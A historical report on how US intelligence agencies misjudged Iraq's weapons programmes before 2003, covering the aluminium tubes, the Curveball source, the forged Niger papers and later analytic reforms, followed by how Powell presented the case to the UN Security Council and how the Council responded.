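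The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Energy Department and INR thought they were for rockets. The WMD Commission collected the technical arguments summarised here.

| Feature | Argument for centrifuges | Argument for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Such strong aluminium suggested a nuclear use | At least fourteen countries had used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it did too |
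| Dimensions | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | Identical to the tubes Iraq used in its Nasser rockets; too narrow and thick-walled for a good centrifuge |
| Precision | Greater than a rocket needed | Less than Iraq had required for its earlier centrifuges; engineers copying a design often ask for too much |
| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube showed high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

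The CIA answered the objection that the tubes would make poor centrifuges by arguing that Iraq might have settled for an old design with aluminium rotors, the only kind it had built without extensive foreign help. The Energy Department replied that one of those designs had never worked beyond a pilot plant, and that Iraq would more likely return to the advanced design it had pursued with German engineers before 1991.

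The size of the order also made little sense for centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines using these tubes to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, but it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department noted that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many.

The tubes' exact match with the Nasser rocket should have settled, or nearly settled, what they were for. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which the CIA relied on for expertise about conventional weapons, said the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. The CIA became more confident because the Army's experts agreed with it. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the most important fact, the Nasser's dimensions, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001.

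The CIA also passed up chances to check its judgment about the tubes. The Nasser was probably a copy of the Italian Medusa rocket, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications to compare them with the tubes. The agency rejected this in early September 2002 on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

The CIA did not invite the Energy Department when it had the tubes spun to see whether they would hold together. An analyst explained to the Senate committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." The first results of later tests, in January 2003, suggested the tubes were too weak. The CIA questioned the method and its contractors issued a correction, but the two agencies disagreed as much as before.

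All the agencies agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes. The CIA emphasised this agreement when it briefed senior officials, but the agreement did not help establish what Iraq intended to do with the tubes. The IAEA had also judged that the tubes were usable in centrifuges but not well suited to them. When its inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they found that the evidence there was completely consistent with Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA responded with reports suggesting that Iraq had fooled the inspectors.

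The Iraq Survey Group agreed with the IAEA that the aluminium tubes were meant for rockets. Iraqi engineers had asked for more precise tubes because their rockets scattered too widely and their superiors wanted quick results. It was less clear why Iraq kept trying to buy precise tubes abroad while accepting lower-quality local ones. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials. It found no centrifuge programme that could have used the tubes.

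### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Until 2000 the agencies thought Iraq could restart biological weapons production but had no reliable evidence that it had done so. Their view changed because of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants to avoid inspectors. The service passed his statements to the DIA, which distributed almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service would not let the Americans question him, claiming he would refuse to speak to them.

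According to the WMD Commission, the DIA's human intelligence branch did not try to check whether Curveball was reliable. It saw itself as a "conduit" and left that to analysts. But analysts could only judge whether his story was plausible and consistent, and it was both. In the Estimate, they described him as a defector the intelligence community considered "credible". They apparently meant that his technical account was possible, though most readers would have thought they were vouching for him.

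US intelligence agencies made stronger claims about Iraq's biological weapons over time, although their main source stayed the same. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators, "we know Iraq has developed" mobile production.

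There had been warnings about Curveball since at least May 2000, when an American official who met him noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In 2001 that service reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. A second foreign service told the CIA in April 2002 that it believed much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally consider fabricators.

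Satellite photographs also cast doubt on his account, because they showed a wall at one site across the path he said the trailers used. Analysts set this aside and suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites.

The doubts became more serious in the autumn of 2002. Over lunch, a CIA division chief asked a representative of the foreign service for access to Curveball, and recalled being told that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. At a meeting in December, one of the chief's subordinates argued with a CIA biological weapons analyst about whether to rely on Curveball. The analyst won, partly because the official who called the meeting considered her the expert on the case. Tenet and his deputy later said they did not remember anyone warning them that Curveball might be inventing his story. The commission concluded that some doubts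 probably reached the deputy in milder form, but it found no evidence that they reached Secretary of State Powell before he used Curveball's claims at the UN.

The agencies thought three other people supported Curveball's account, but each had provided just one report. One later took his statement back. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam, and the DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002. The DIA sent out a notice but did not recall his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his. His information was back in use a few months later and went into the Estimate. CIA investigators found no connection between Curveball himself and the exile group. He probably lied to get permanent asylum.

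UN inspectors tested part of the story before the war. The WMD Commission disclosed that UNMOVIC inspections had discredited Curveball in February 2003, as the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis pointed out in a 2005 post on Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq's missing WMD, written at the time*.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group questioned more than sixty people who might have known about the mobile plants, and none gave evidence that the plants existed. Investigators visited the main site, Djerf al-Nadaf, six times. They found two-metre walls where trailers had supposedly driven in, and established that the walls already stood in 1997, when the plant was reportedly there. At another site, the doorways were too low for the trailers. Looting and staff changes kept the group from settling the matter at every site, and it thought some witnesses were withholding information, though not necessarily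 about the plants.

Curveball's personal history also contradicted his account. He had described a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reporting in May, more than a year after the invasion. Two trailers that American officials had presented as mobile weapons plants were actually for making hydrogen. Isenberg and Davis (2004) said in *Unravelling the Known Unknowns* that the hydrogen was for artillery balloons.

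### The Niger papers

In late 2001 and early 2002, another foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports on an alleged agreement by Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a partly refined form of uranium. One contained what the service said was the exact text of the agreement. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002.

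Wilson's trip did not settle the question, because analysts could find support for either view in the report on it. Niger's former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium sale to Iraq. But he also said that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he had taken to mean uranium.

The Estimate reported that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium but did not include this among its main conclusions. Most agencies gave it little weight. Iraq already had about 550 tonnes of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium at a site that the IAEA inspected every year, though getting more from abroad would have let Iraq avoid using that supply.

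An Italian journalist gave the supposed contract and other papers to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, a few days after the agencies finished the Estimate. INR soon warned that the papers might not be genuine, but the CIA's analysts did not obtain copies for several months. Until then, they answered questions about the deal as before, without mentioning INR's doubts. President Bush, citing the British government, said in his January 2003 State of the Union address that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa.

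The forgery was easy to spot. After the United States gave the IAEA copies of the papers, its experts found forged signatures, wrong titles, misspelled words and a reference to an outdated law. One paper mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA agreed that the papers were fake, concluded that the original reports were based on them, and withdrew those reports in April 2003.

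The WMD Commission called the delay in examining the papers "a major failure of the intelligence system". The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It did find a record from May 2001 of a Ugandan businessman offering uranium to Iraq's embassy in Nairobi. The embassy told him that Iraq did not deal in such materials because of sanctions.

### Tanker trucks in satellite photographs

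Early in 2002 the agencies estimated that Iraq had 10 to 100 tonnes of chemical agent, a range based largely on the old accounting gaps. In the October Estimate they raised the range to 100 to 500 tonnes, "much of it added in the last year". They admitted in the same sentence that they had little specific information about the stockpile.

The claim about new chemical weapons production came mainly from photographs of trucks. Analysts saw "Samarra-type" tankers at ammunition depots. Iraq had used these trucks to move chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the 1991 war, so analysts took them, together with unusual security and freshly graded soil at some sites, as a sign that chemical weapons were there. Because they saw many such movements, they concluded that Iraq had already distributed the weapons to its forces and must therefore have started making them again within the past year.

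Each step added uncertainty, but the agencies stated without qualification that Iraq "has begun renewed production" of four chemical agents. If analysts had been, for example, 80 percent sure of each of the three inferences, assuming the previous one was correct, the chance that all three were right would have been about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The first inference was also the weakest, since the tankers could just as well have been carrying water or standing by in case of fire.

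Analysts made a different kind of mistake when they thought the truck movements were increasing. The United States more than doubled its satellite photography of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and expanded it again in March 2002, the month analysts began to notice more trucks. If a truck visits a depot on one day in ten, ten photographs taken on different days will catch it about once, and a hundred will catch it about ten times, even though the truck is visiting no more often.

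Analysts could have avoided this by comparing only places that satellites had photographed regularly before. They had no such record for many ordinary ammunition depots, including the one at Musayyib, which they considered one of the most suspicious sites in Iraq. Some analysts did not know that the pattern of photography had changed. The WMD Commission said that this change could have explained at least part of the apparent increase.

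After the war, imagery analysts re-examined the Musayyib photographs using interviews with the site's former commanders. They concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

The human sources on chemical weapons were few and often poor. One reported that a castor oil factory could produce the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans contain ricin, a different poison, so analysts assumed he meant that the factory could make both. Another source claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd but kept the parts of his reporting that seemed possible. They also doubted his description of mobile laboratories making "tons" of nerve agent. The CIA later declared him a fabricator.

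### How the mistakes reinforced one another

Analysts were willing to infer so much partly because they had underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but inspectors then found a much larger programme than any intelligence agency had suspected. Before the 1991 war they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to more than 30,000. In 2002 some analysts worried about another such surprise, and criticism of the agencies for failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 probably added to the pressure not to miss a threat.

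This history was a good reason to suspect Iraq, but it did not show what Iraq was doing in 2002. The agencies had relied heavily on UN inspectors for information until 1998, and when the inspectors left, the agencies had no spies of their own in Iraq reporting on its weapons. With so little new information, they kept relying on what they already believed. The Senate committee found that managers told intelligence officers to find out where Iraq was hiding weapons and how many it had, but never whether it had any. When Iraqis said there were no weapons, officers tended to dismiss them as ignorant or lying.

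The agencies had methods for challenging a shared belief, such as asking a separate team to argue the opposite case. The committee found no sign that anyone had used them on the basic assumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The CIA did ask contractors to study the tubes, but it gave them only its own information, and they finished in a day.

The same assumption let analysts discount almost any evidence against it. They called Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets a "cover story". After UN inspectors had searched for years without finding mobile laboratories, the CIA wrote that the laboratories must be "well hidden". Each failed search should have made the analysts at least slightly less sure, because a search is more likely to fail when there is nothing to find. The failures did not prove that the laboratories didn't exist, and Iraq had hidden things successfully before.

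Some analysts had doubts about the chemical stockpile, but the reports of mobile biological laboratories persuaded them that Iraq was hiding weapons in general. One CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence". Most of the confidence about biological weapons came from Curveball, a source who claimed to know about that programme. His claims therefore also made analysts more certain about chemical weapons, and the two conclusions then seemed to support each other.

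Senior officials had little chance of noticing when reports relied on a single source. The Estimate attributed its claims about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". President Bush received short articles in his daily intelligence briefing, and the commission noted that a stream of articles on one subject could feel like growing confirmation even when they all relied on the same source.

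### Whether the mistake was reasonable

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who wrote about the case in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), thought the agencies were wrong but not foolish. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors for years, and the simplest explanation was that he still had something to hide. Few people could think of a convincing reason for him to act this way otherwise. Jervis argued that better analysis would have made the agencies much less certain, but would probably not have led them to the truth.

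The WMD Commission similarly did not blame the agencies for suspecting that Iraq had kept weapons, and thought that even a spy close to Saddam would have left some doubt. But it said they should have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew. At least one official who worked on the Estimate rejected even that criticism. In a statement quoted by ProCon, the official reported having traced the origin of every judgment in the Estimate and still believing the agencies had been "on solid ground".

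The best reply to Jervis is that some people inside the government had better answers at the time. The Energy Department was right about the tubes, INR about the tubes and Niger, and the Air Force about the drones. CIA officers who dealt with the foreign service handling Curveball were right to distrust him. None of these judgments depended on information that came out only after the invasion, and those about the tubes relied on measurements that anyone with access could have checked.

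This reply is stronger on nuclear weapons than on chemical and biological stocks, where the released text records no dissent. Isenberg and Davis criticised officials for ignoring evidence that many biological agents do not keep for long. That evidence was a good reason to doubt that old stocks were still dangerous, but it could not show that Iraq had made no new ones. On the evidence available in October 2002, a careful analyst could have written that Iraq might well have kept some weapons, but not that it had them.

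By early 2003 the agencies had less excuse for being so sure. Inspectors had returned and were visiting the suspected sites. They found no evidence of weapons work at the Amiriyah vaccine institute, which the agencies had named in the Estimate as a place that could make biological agents. Many analysts put this down to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. The agencies had not found any chemical agent either, but in a new document in January they repeated their estimate that Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes of it.

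### The reforms that followed

By 2005 the DIA had begun to reissue fabricators' reports with a warning or withdrawal notice attached, and the CIA was working on rules to link reports to later corrections across all the agencies. But the WMD Commission found that the agencies still had no electronic record of which sources lay behind which finished papers, so they could not easily trace the effects of a bad report. The CIA was also slow to correct its analysis. As of March 2005 it had not published a new assessment of the tubes, although its analysts now agreed that the tubes had been for rockets.

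In December 2004, Congress passed a law that created a Director of National Intelligence and separated the job of overseeing all the intelligence agencies from that of running the CIA. Tenet had held both jobs, and he told the Senate committee that he had not known about the dispute over the tubes until September 2002, more than a year after it began.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised it in 2015. The directive requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, to consider alternative explanations, and to explain when a judgment has changed. The revised version also assigns probabilities to common terms, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. A related directive sets rules for citing sources. An analyst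 following these rules could not have presented Curveball as several sources, or moved from "could have" to "has" without giving a reason.

There is little public evidence about how well the standards work. *Better Together* (Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could apply them consistently by having fifteen people grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems against the directive's criteria. Individual graders often disagreed, even after training, but averaging several graders' scores gave much more reliable results, and the researchers recommended using at least three. The study did not test whether reports with higher grades were more accurate. That is much harder to measure, because most real assessments stay secret and agencies can rarely check one as thoroughly as they could in Iraq after the invasion.

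## What the United States told the Security Council and how the Council answered

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the agencies' conclusions to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He showed 45 slides and played three recordings of intercepted Iraqi conversations while George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, sat behind him. According to CNN's *Colin Powell Addresses Security Council* (2003), thirteen of the fifteen members had sent their foreign ministers.

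Powell gave two reasons for speaking (full text in the White House's *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, 2003). The first was to support the inspectors, and he repeated what they had reported in January, that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament and that its declaration left old questions open. The second was to tell the Council what the United States knew about Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorism, for which he relied on intelligence that was mostly wrong.

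### How officials wrote the speech

The speech began as an answer to Iraq's declaration. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that in early December 2002 the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, asked the CIA to prepare a response. The NSC found the result thinner than the October Estimate and asked for more. A senior intelligence officer then rewrote it as a speech without yet knowing who would give it. On 24 January the NSC again asked for more because it thought the nuclear case was weak.

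By 28 January the White House had chosen Powell to present its case to the Council. President Bush hoped for a second resolution, which Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wanted. In a memoir passage quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, Bush wrote that Powell "had credibility as a highly respected diplomat known to be reluctant about" war, and that he expected Powell to do a careful job. Powell's reputation therefore became part of the case, because listeners who could not see the secret files could assume that someone reluctant about war had checked them.

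Powell checked the claims over four days and nights at CIA headquarters. Vice President Dick Cheney's office had sent the State Department its own version of the case, more than 40 pages long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*. Powers (2003) reported in *Secrets, lies and yellow cake* that Powell refused to use several claims with strong support in the White House or the Pentagon. He left out the alleged uranium deal with Niger, the mapping software, and the idea that Saddam had a part in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

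Some of the material the CIA offered was wrong. One draft included a line, which Powell did not use, saying that the aluminium tubes were so delicate that rolling one under his hand on the table would deform it. Energy Department engineers told the Senate committee that this was untrue of high-strength aluminium 3.3 millimetres thick.

Officials later disagreed about what standard they had applied. A State Department officer recalled that Powell wanted every piece of intelligence corroborated, and that "single source information did not go in the speech." A CIA analyst and another official said they knew of no such rule.

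The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, graded a draft on 31 January. It rated arguments from one star, for a claim that was plausible but not strong, to five, for a "smoking gun", and marked others "WEAK". The Senate committee counted 38 items that INR considered weak or unsubstantiated. Officials removed 28 of them or changed them enough to meet INR's objection, leaving ten.

INR found the next draft "vastly improved" when it commented again on 3 February, but it listed seven remaining problems. The committee judged that officials dealt with three. The other four went to the Council:

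- Powell repeatedly presented reports from human sources as fact, with phrases such as "we know that".
- He said Iraqi agents were driving key files around the countryside in cars to keep them from inspectors, which INR called "highly questionable".
- He said a missile brigade had dispersed warheads filled with biological agents, which INR also called "highly questionable".
- He said Iraq's tubes were made to a far higher precision than comparable American rockets required. INR had pointed out that an American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy and had similar tolerances.

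INR's objections were narrower than this list may suggest. The bureau marked much of the speech as weak, but it still believed that Iraq was hiding something. It gave five stars to the passages on Iraq's history of deception and on the old gaps in its biological accounts. It did not challenge the claims about mobile laboratories, and it thought there was "an even chance" that Iraq's biological arsenal included smallpox. It also suggested that Powell ask why anyone should trust what Iraq said about recent activity when it was still lying about the old questions.

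A sharper warning came too late, on 3 or 4 February, from a Defense Department employee working at the CIA. He was the only American intelligence official who had met Curveball. After reading the biological section, which relied on Curveball and three other sources for the mobile laboratories, he emailed a superior with doubts about the sources, including one he said had been "deemed a fabricator". The superior replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. The two men met that evening, but the warning went no further. The superior later told the Senate committee that the CIA's biological weapons analysts had already heard these concerns many times, and that he had expected a war because of what he read in the newspapers.

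Another official could have recognised the fabricator. He came from the military service that had issued the warning notice about that source, knew about the notice, and attended two of the drafting meetings. But the draft did not name the source or say which agency had handled him, so the official did not realise it was the same man.

### What Powell claimed

Powell assured the Council that he was offering "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence", not assertions. Powers counted 34 claims about Iraq's weapons and its efforts to hide them. The table compares some of these claims with what the Senate committee found in the agencies' files and what investigators learned after the invasion.

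| Powell's claim | What the agencies had | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent | An estimate based on accounting gaps and truck movements | No stocks |
| Four bunkers at Taji hold chemical munitions | Photographs of a guard post and a truck with other possible uses | No stocks |
| A human source confirmed chemical weapons movements photographed at Musayyib in May 2002 | One report, about possible movements from August to November | Ordinary maintenance and supply work |
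| A missile brigade hid biological warheads in palm groves | One CIA report, dated January 2003 | No biological weapons |
| Small drones could deliver biological agents, even to the United States | A disputed judgment; most analysts thought other uses came first | Drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Iraq has up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles | "No direct evidence", only accounting gaps | None kept after 1991 |
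| Iraq sought magnets of the same weight as those in its old centrifuges | The old magnets of that weight were of a different alloy | No centrifuge programme |
| The Al Samoud 2 missile breaks the 150 km limit | Intelligence and Iraq's own test data | Correct |

Powell described Iraq's stock of chemical agent with more certainty than the Estimate had. In the Estimate, the agencies admitted they had "little specific information" and judged that Saddam "probably" held at least 100 tonnes and "possibly" as much as 500. Powell left out the admission and both qualifying words. He called this range "our conservative estimate" of what Iraq had "today", and said that even 100 tons could cause mass casualties across an area nearly five times the size of Manhattan.

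A few minutes earlier he had gone through the old gaps in Iraq's chemical accounts. Analysts had derived the stock estimate partly from these gaps, but a listener could easily have taken the two for separate pieces of evidence.

Powell was more certain of some claims than others. He told the Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, and that he did not know exactly what Iraq had been moving at nearly 30 sites shortly before inspections resumed. Cirincione (2003) noted the same day, in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, that Powell also did not repeat the charge that Iraq had restarted large-scale production of chemical weapons. But Powell said "we know, we know from sources" about the palm groves, and that there could be "no doubt" about biological weapons.

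### The recordings

In the first recording, from the day before inspections resumed, two Republican Guard officers worried that inspectors might see a "modified vehicle". One assured the other, "We evacuated everything." INR thought this was virtually conclusive evidence that the officers were hiding a prohibited vehicle, presumably one that broke the rules of the UN's oil-for-food programme. But INR was uneasy about how the speech used the recording. Officials had cut details from the transcript to protect intelligence sources, and the shortened version suggested equipment for long-range missiles. The full evidence pointed more towards air-defence missiles, which resolution 687 had not banned. Iraq was probably hiding something other than a weapon of mass destruction.

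The second recording was from 30 January. Powell said that inspectors had found twelve empty chemical warheads two weeks earlier and that Iraq had promised to look for more. He then read out an exchange in which headquarters told an officer in the field that inspectors were checking for "forbidden ammo". In Powell's version, headquarters had ordered the officer to "clean out all of the areas" and "make sure there is nothing there".

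The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) reports that neither phrase was in the State Department's own translation, in which headquarters said only that it had sent a message "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas". It quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, who wrote that Powell had decided to add his own interpretation to the script. The addition reversed the apparent meaning, because a government keeping its promise to search would give an order to inspect a scrapyard for old chemical shells.

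The Iraq Survey Group later found that five days before this conversation, the head of Iraq's liaison office with the inspectors had met Republican Guard commanders. He warned them that the government would hold them responsible if inspectors found banned weapons in their units, and the commanders set up committees to make sure nothing was left. This fits the innocent reading well, but headquarters also told the officer to destroy the message after carrying out its instructions, which fits less well. Powell asked why Iraq would destroy proof that it was cooperating. Iraqi officials may have feared how outsiders would interpret the message, since they were already removing anything ambiguous from their papers.

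The same habit may explain the third recording, in which one officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up in the wireless instructions. Powell said this meant "Don't give any evidence that we have these horrible agents". Those words are in quotation marks in the White House transcript, although they were not in the exchange he had just read out. He added that the conversation confirmed what the United States knew. But Iraqi officials had told staff never to mention nerve gas even when there was none to hide, so an order to delete the phrase was poor evidence that Iraq had the agent.

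The Intercept accuses Powell of fabricating evidence. He did attribute words to the officers that they had not said, though he may have believed he was only clarifying what they meant. In 2004 he said the sourcing for the speech had turned out to be "inaccurate and wrong, and in some cases deliberately misleading", and that he regretted it.

### The photographs

Powell showed two satellite photographs of the Taji ammunition depot, north of Baghdad. In the first, he said, four of the fifteen bunkers were storing chemical munitions. He cited as "sure signs" a small building for special guards and monitoring equipment, and a decontamination vehicle parked nearby. In the second, from 22 December, the vehicle had gone and UN inspectors were arriving. The inspectors found nothing, and Powell suggested somebody had tipped Iraq off.

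INR had warned that a "decontamination vehicle" was a water truck, which could have legitimate uses. It suggested the safer phrase "a vehicle used for chemical weapon decontamination". At one suspected site, whose name is blacked out in the Senate committee's report, Iraq had told inspectors that soldiers were moving conventional explosives in an exercise, with a fire truck standing by. INR thought this explanation might be plausible.

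The Council could not learn much from the empty bunkers, because inspectors would have found nothing whether Iraq had removed chemical shells before the inspection or had never stored any there.

Powell showed a photograph of trucks at the Amiriyah vaccine institute and said that such a convoy was "something we almost never see at this facility". An analyst at the agency that interpreted satellite images had gone through older pictures and concluded that the activity was routine, and several colleagues agreed with him. The analyst responsible for the site did a separate review and still thought it unusual. The agency had no way to get an independent opinion when its analysts disagreed. The first analyst mentioned his doubts to his supervisors but thought the matter minor, and he was surprised to hear the claim in Powell's speech.

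Powell overstated the evidence about Musayyib, the depot where analysts had seen tanker trucks, on three points. He said that Iraq had used the site to move chemical weapons for at least three years, but the Senate committee found evidence of possible movements only in the spring of 2002. He said a human source had confirmed a movement "at that time", but the source had described a later period. He also said Iraqis had scraped away the topsoil "in order to conceal chemical weapons evidence", but the photo analysts had written that such grading was a common fire precaution at ammunition depots and that it could also hide traces of chemical weapons.

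### The drones

The drone claim combined a real discovery with a weak inference. Iraq had declared that its drones could fly 80 kilometres, but American intelligence had tracked one flying 500 kilometres nonstop around a circuit on 27 June 2002. Powell pointed out that Iraq had not declared this test. Cirincione, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment who was sceptical of much of the speech, called this the only new weapons capability that Powell had clearly demonstrated.

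The flight showed the drone's range but not what it would carry. Powell said that Iraq could use small drones to deliver biological agents to its neighbours or, if it transported them, to other countries including the United States. The previous autumn, an Air Force intelligence centre had briefed defence officials that the small drones were designed to carry cameras, radio jammers and similar equipment. The Senate committee found that most analysts considered such conventional missions the main purpose. Council members heard about the dispute over the tubes, but Powell did not mention the Air Force's dissent over the drones, which the CIA had cut from the public version of the Estimate, as the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported.

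### What Powell left out

Powell correctly told the Council that Iraq had admitted making four tons of the nerve agent VX only after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995. He did not mention that Kamel had told UN inspectors that year that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical, biological and other banned weapons, or that Kamel had said the same on CNN. When asked about this in 2006, Powell said he had not known.

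Kamel had organised much of Iraq's deception himself and could not vouch for what Iraq did after he left, so his statement was not proof. But it directly answered the question before the Council, and Powell was citing Kamel's defection as evidence of Iraq's lies.

Powell also praised a "fine paper" on Iraqi deception that the British government had released the day before. Journalists soon discovered that officials had copied large parts of it without attribution from an article by Ibrahim al-Marashi, a doctoral student in California. A British parliamentary committee, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, concluded that the resulting publicity drew attention away from Iraq's actual concealment. The government answered that nobody had challenged the paper's overall accuracy.

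### How inspectors tested the claims

When Blix briefed the Council on 14 February, he discussed the photographs of only one site, a munitions depot with supposed decontamination trucks. His description matches Taji. Iraq had declared the site and would have expected an inspection there. Blix said that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine as an attempt to hide banned weapons. He considered the pictures inconclusive but did not say that Powell was wrong.

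Powell told the Council that an American tip had led inspectors to about 2,000 pages of documents in a nuclear scientist's home, and called this "dramatic confirmation" that Iraqis were hiding files. ElBaradei reported on 14 February that the papers concerned work the IAEA already knew about and that they did not change its conclusions.

By 7 March the inspectors had checked more of the intelligence, according to their reports in the Acronym Institute's *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*. They had looked for mobile biological plants and found mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. They had used ground-penetrating radar to look for underground weapons sites and found none. The U-2 spy planes that Powell had accused Iraq of blocking were now flying.

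Blix did not claim to have disproved the reports. A few trucks on Iraq's roads were hard to find, as Powell had stressed, and Blix wanted Iraq's help in setting up random road checks. He also said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

The IAEA's ElBaradei went further, saying that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his staff had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He rejected the Niger papers as forgeries and thought the tubes were for rockets. The magnets Iraq had declared were in missile guidance systems, electricity meters, field telephones and other machines, and none could be used directly in a centrifuge. He also reported that industrial capacity at most Iraqi sites had declined substantially over the previous four years, which satellite photographs could not easily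 show. He blamed the decline on poor maintenance and the loss of foreign support and skilled workers.

Cheney dismissed the IAEA's findings on 16 March, saying it had "consistently underestimated or missed" what Saddam was doing. The agency had missed a large nuclear programme before the 1991 war. Cheney used that failure to reject a finding that turned out to be correct, and he did not say what was wrong with the new inspections.

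In *WMD in Iraq*, Cirincione, Mathews and Perkovich (2004) concluded that the inspectors had been in the process of finding what was there. That was easier to see after nine months of American searches had turned up no stocks than in March 2003, when the inspectors still had a long list of open questions.

### How the Council divided

Powell had asked whether any Council member could "honestly rise in defense of this false declaration", and none really did. In a written reply to the UN, carried by ReliefWeb, Iraq insisted that nobody could conceal the production of such weapons and that the committee Powell had accused of spying on inspectors existed to help them. But when the foreign ministers met again on 7 March, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, observed that none of them had said Iraq was in full compliance.

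Their speeches show how close they were on the facts and how far apart on the remedy.

| Member | How its foreign minister spoke of the weapons | What the government wanted |
|---|---|---|
| China | "the WMD possessed by Iraq" | More inspections and no new resolution |
| France | "any existing inventories or programs" | A ranked list of tasks, with progress reports every three weeks |
| Germany | "the international threat posed by Iraqi weapons of mass destruction" | A deadline for each open problem |
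| Russia | "questions left open" about banned programmes | More inspections, then long-term monitoring |
| United Kingdom | Iraq must give up "all of its weapons of mass destruction" | A final deadline, backed by force |

Some of this was stock language from Council resolutions, so it is not firm evidence of what each government privately believed. The French and Russian ministers left open whether any weapons existed, while the Chinese and German ministers spoke as though they did. Outside the Council, Cirincione wrote in February that most experts assumed Iraq still had some chemical weapons, though perhaps only a few.

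He thought Council members needed "little convincing that Saddam is a liar". They wanted proof that Iraq actually had chemical or biological weapons, and Powell had not provided it. They also disagreed with Washington about the danger. Most believed sanctions, inspectors and the troops on Iraq's borders had contained Saddam, and they feared an invasion more than any weapons he might still have.

These were separate objections. A government could accept that Iraq probably had some old mustard shells and still think inspectors could deal with them. Another could agree that hidden stocks would justify war but find Powell's photographs unconvincing. Better evidence might have won over only the second government. The Council's refusal to authorise war therefore did not mean that it had found the accusation false.

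The French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, argued mainly about what the Council should do. He asked why it should "smash the instruments that have just proven their effectiveness" when Iraq was destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles. He offered to shorten the 120-day timetable for judging Iraq's progress, but would not accept an ultimatum while inspectors were reporting cooperation. He acknowledged that American and British troops had helped bring about that cooperation. Straw replied that the more than 200,000 troops were the main reason for it, and that diplomacy worked only when backed by a credible threat.

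The two sides also disagreed about what inspections could show. Blix estimated that resolving the main remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". Straw said that Iraq already had "the answer book" and that telling the truth took only seconds, but Iraq's records were incomplete because it had destroyed many of them. Powell told the same meeting that the real question was whether Iraq's leaders had decided to disarm. He said that neither the number of inspectors nor the list of open issues could settle it, and on that view more inspections could not clear Iraq.

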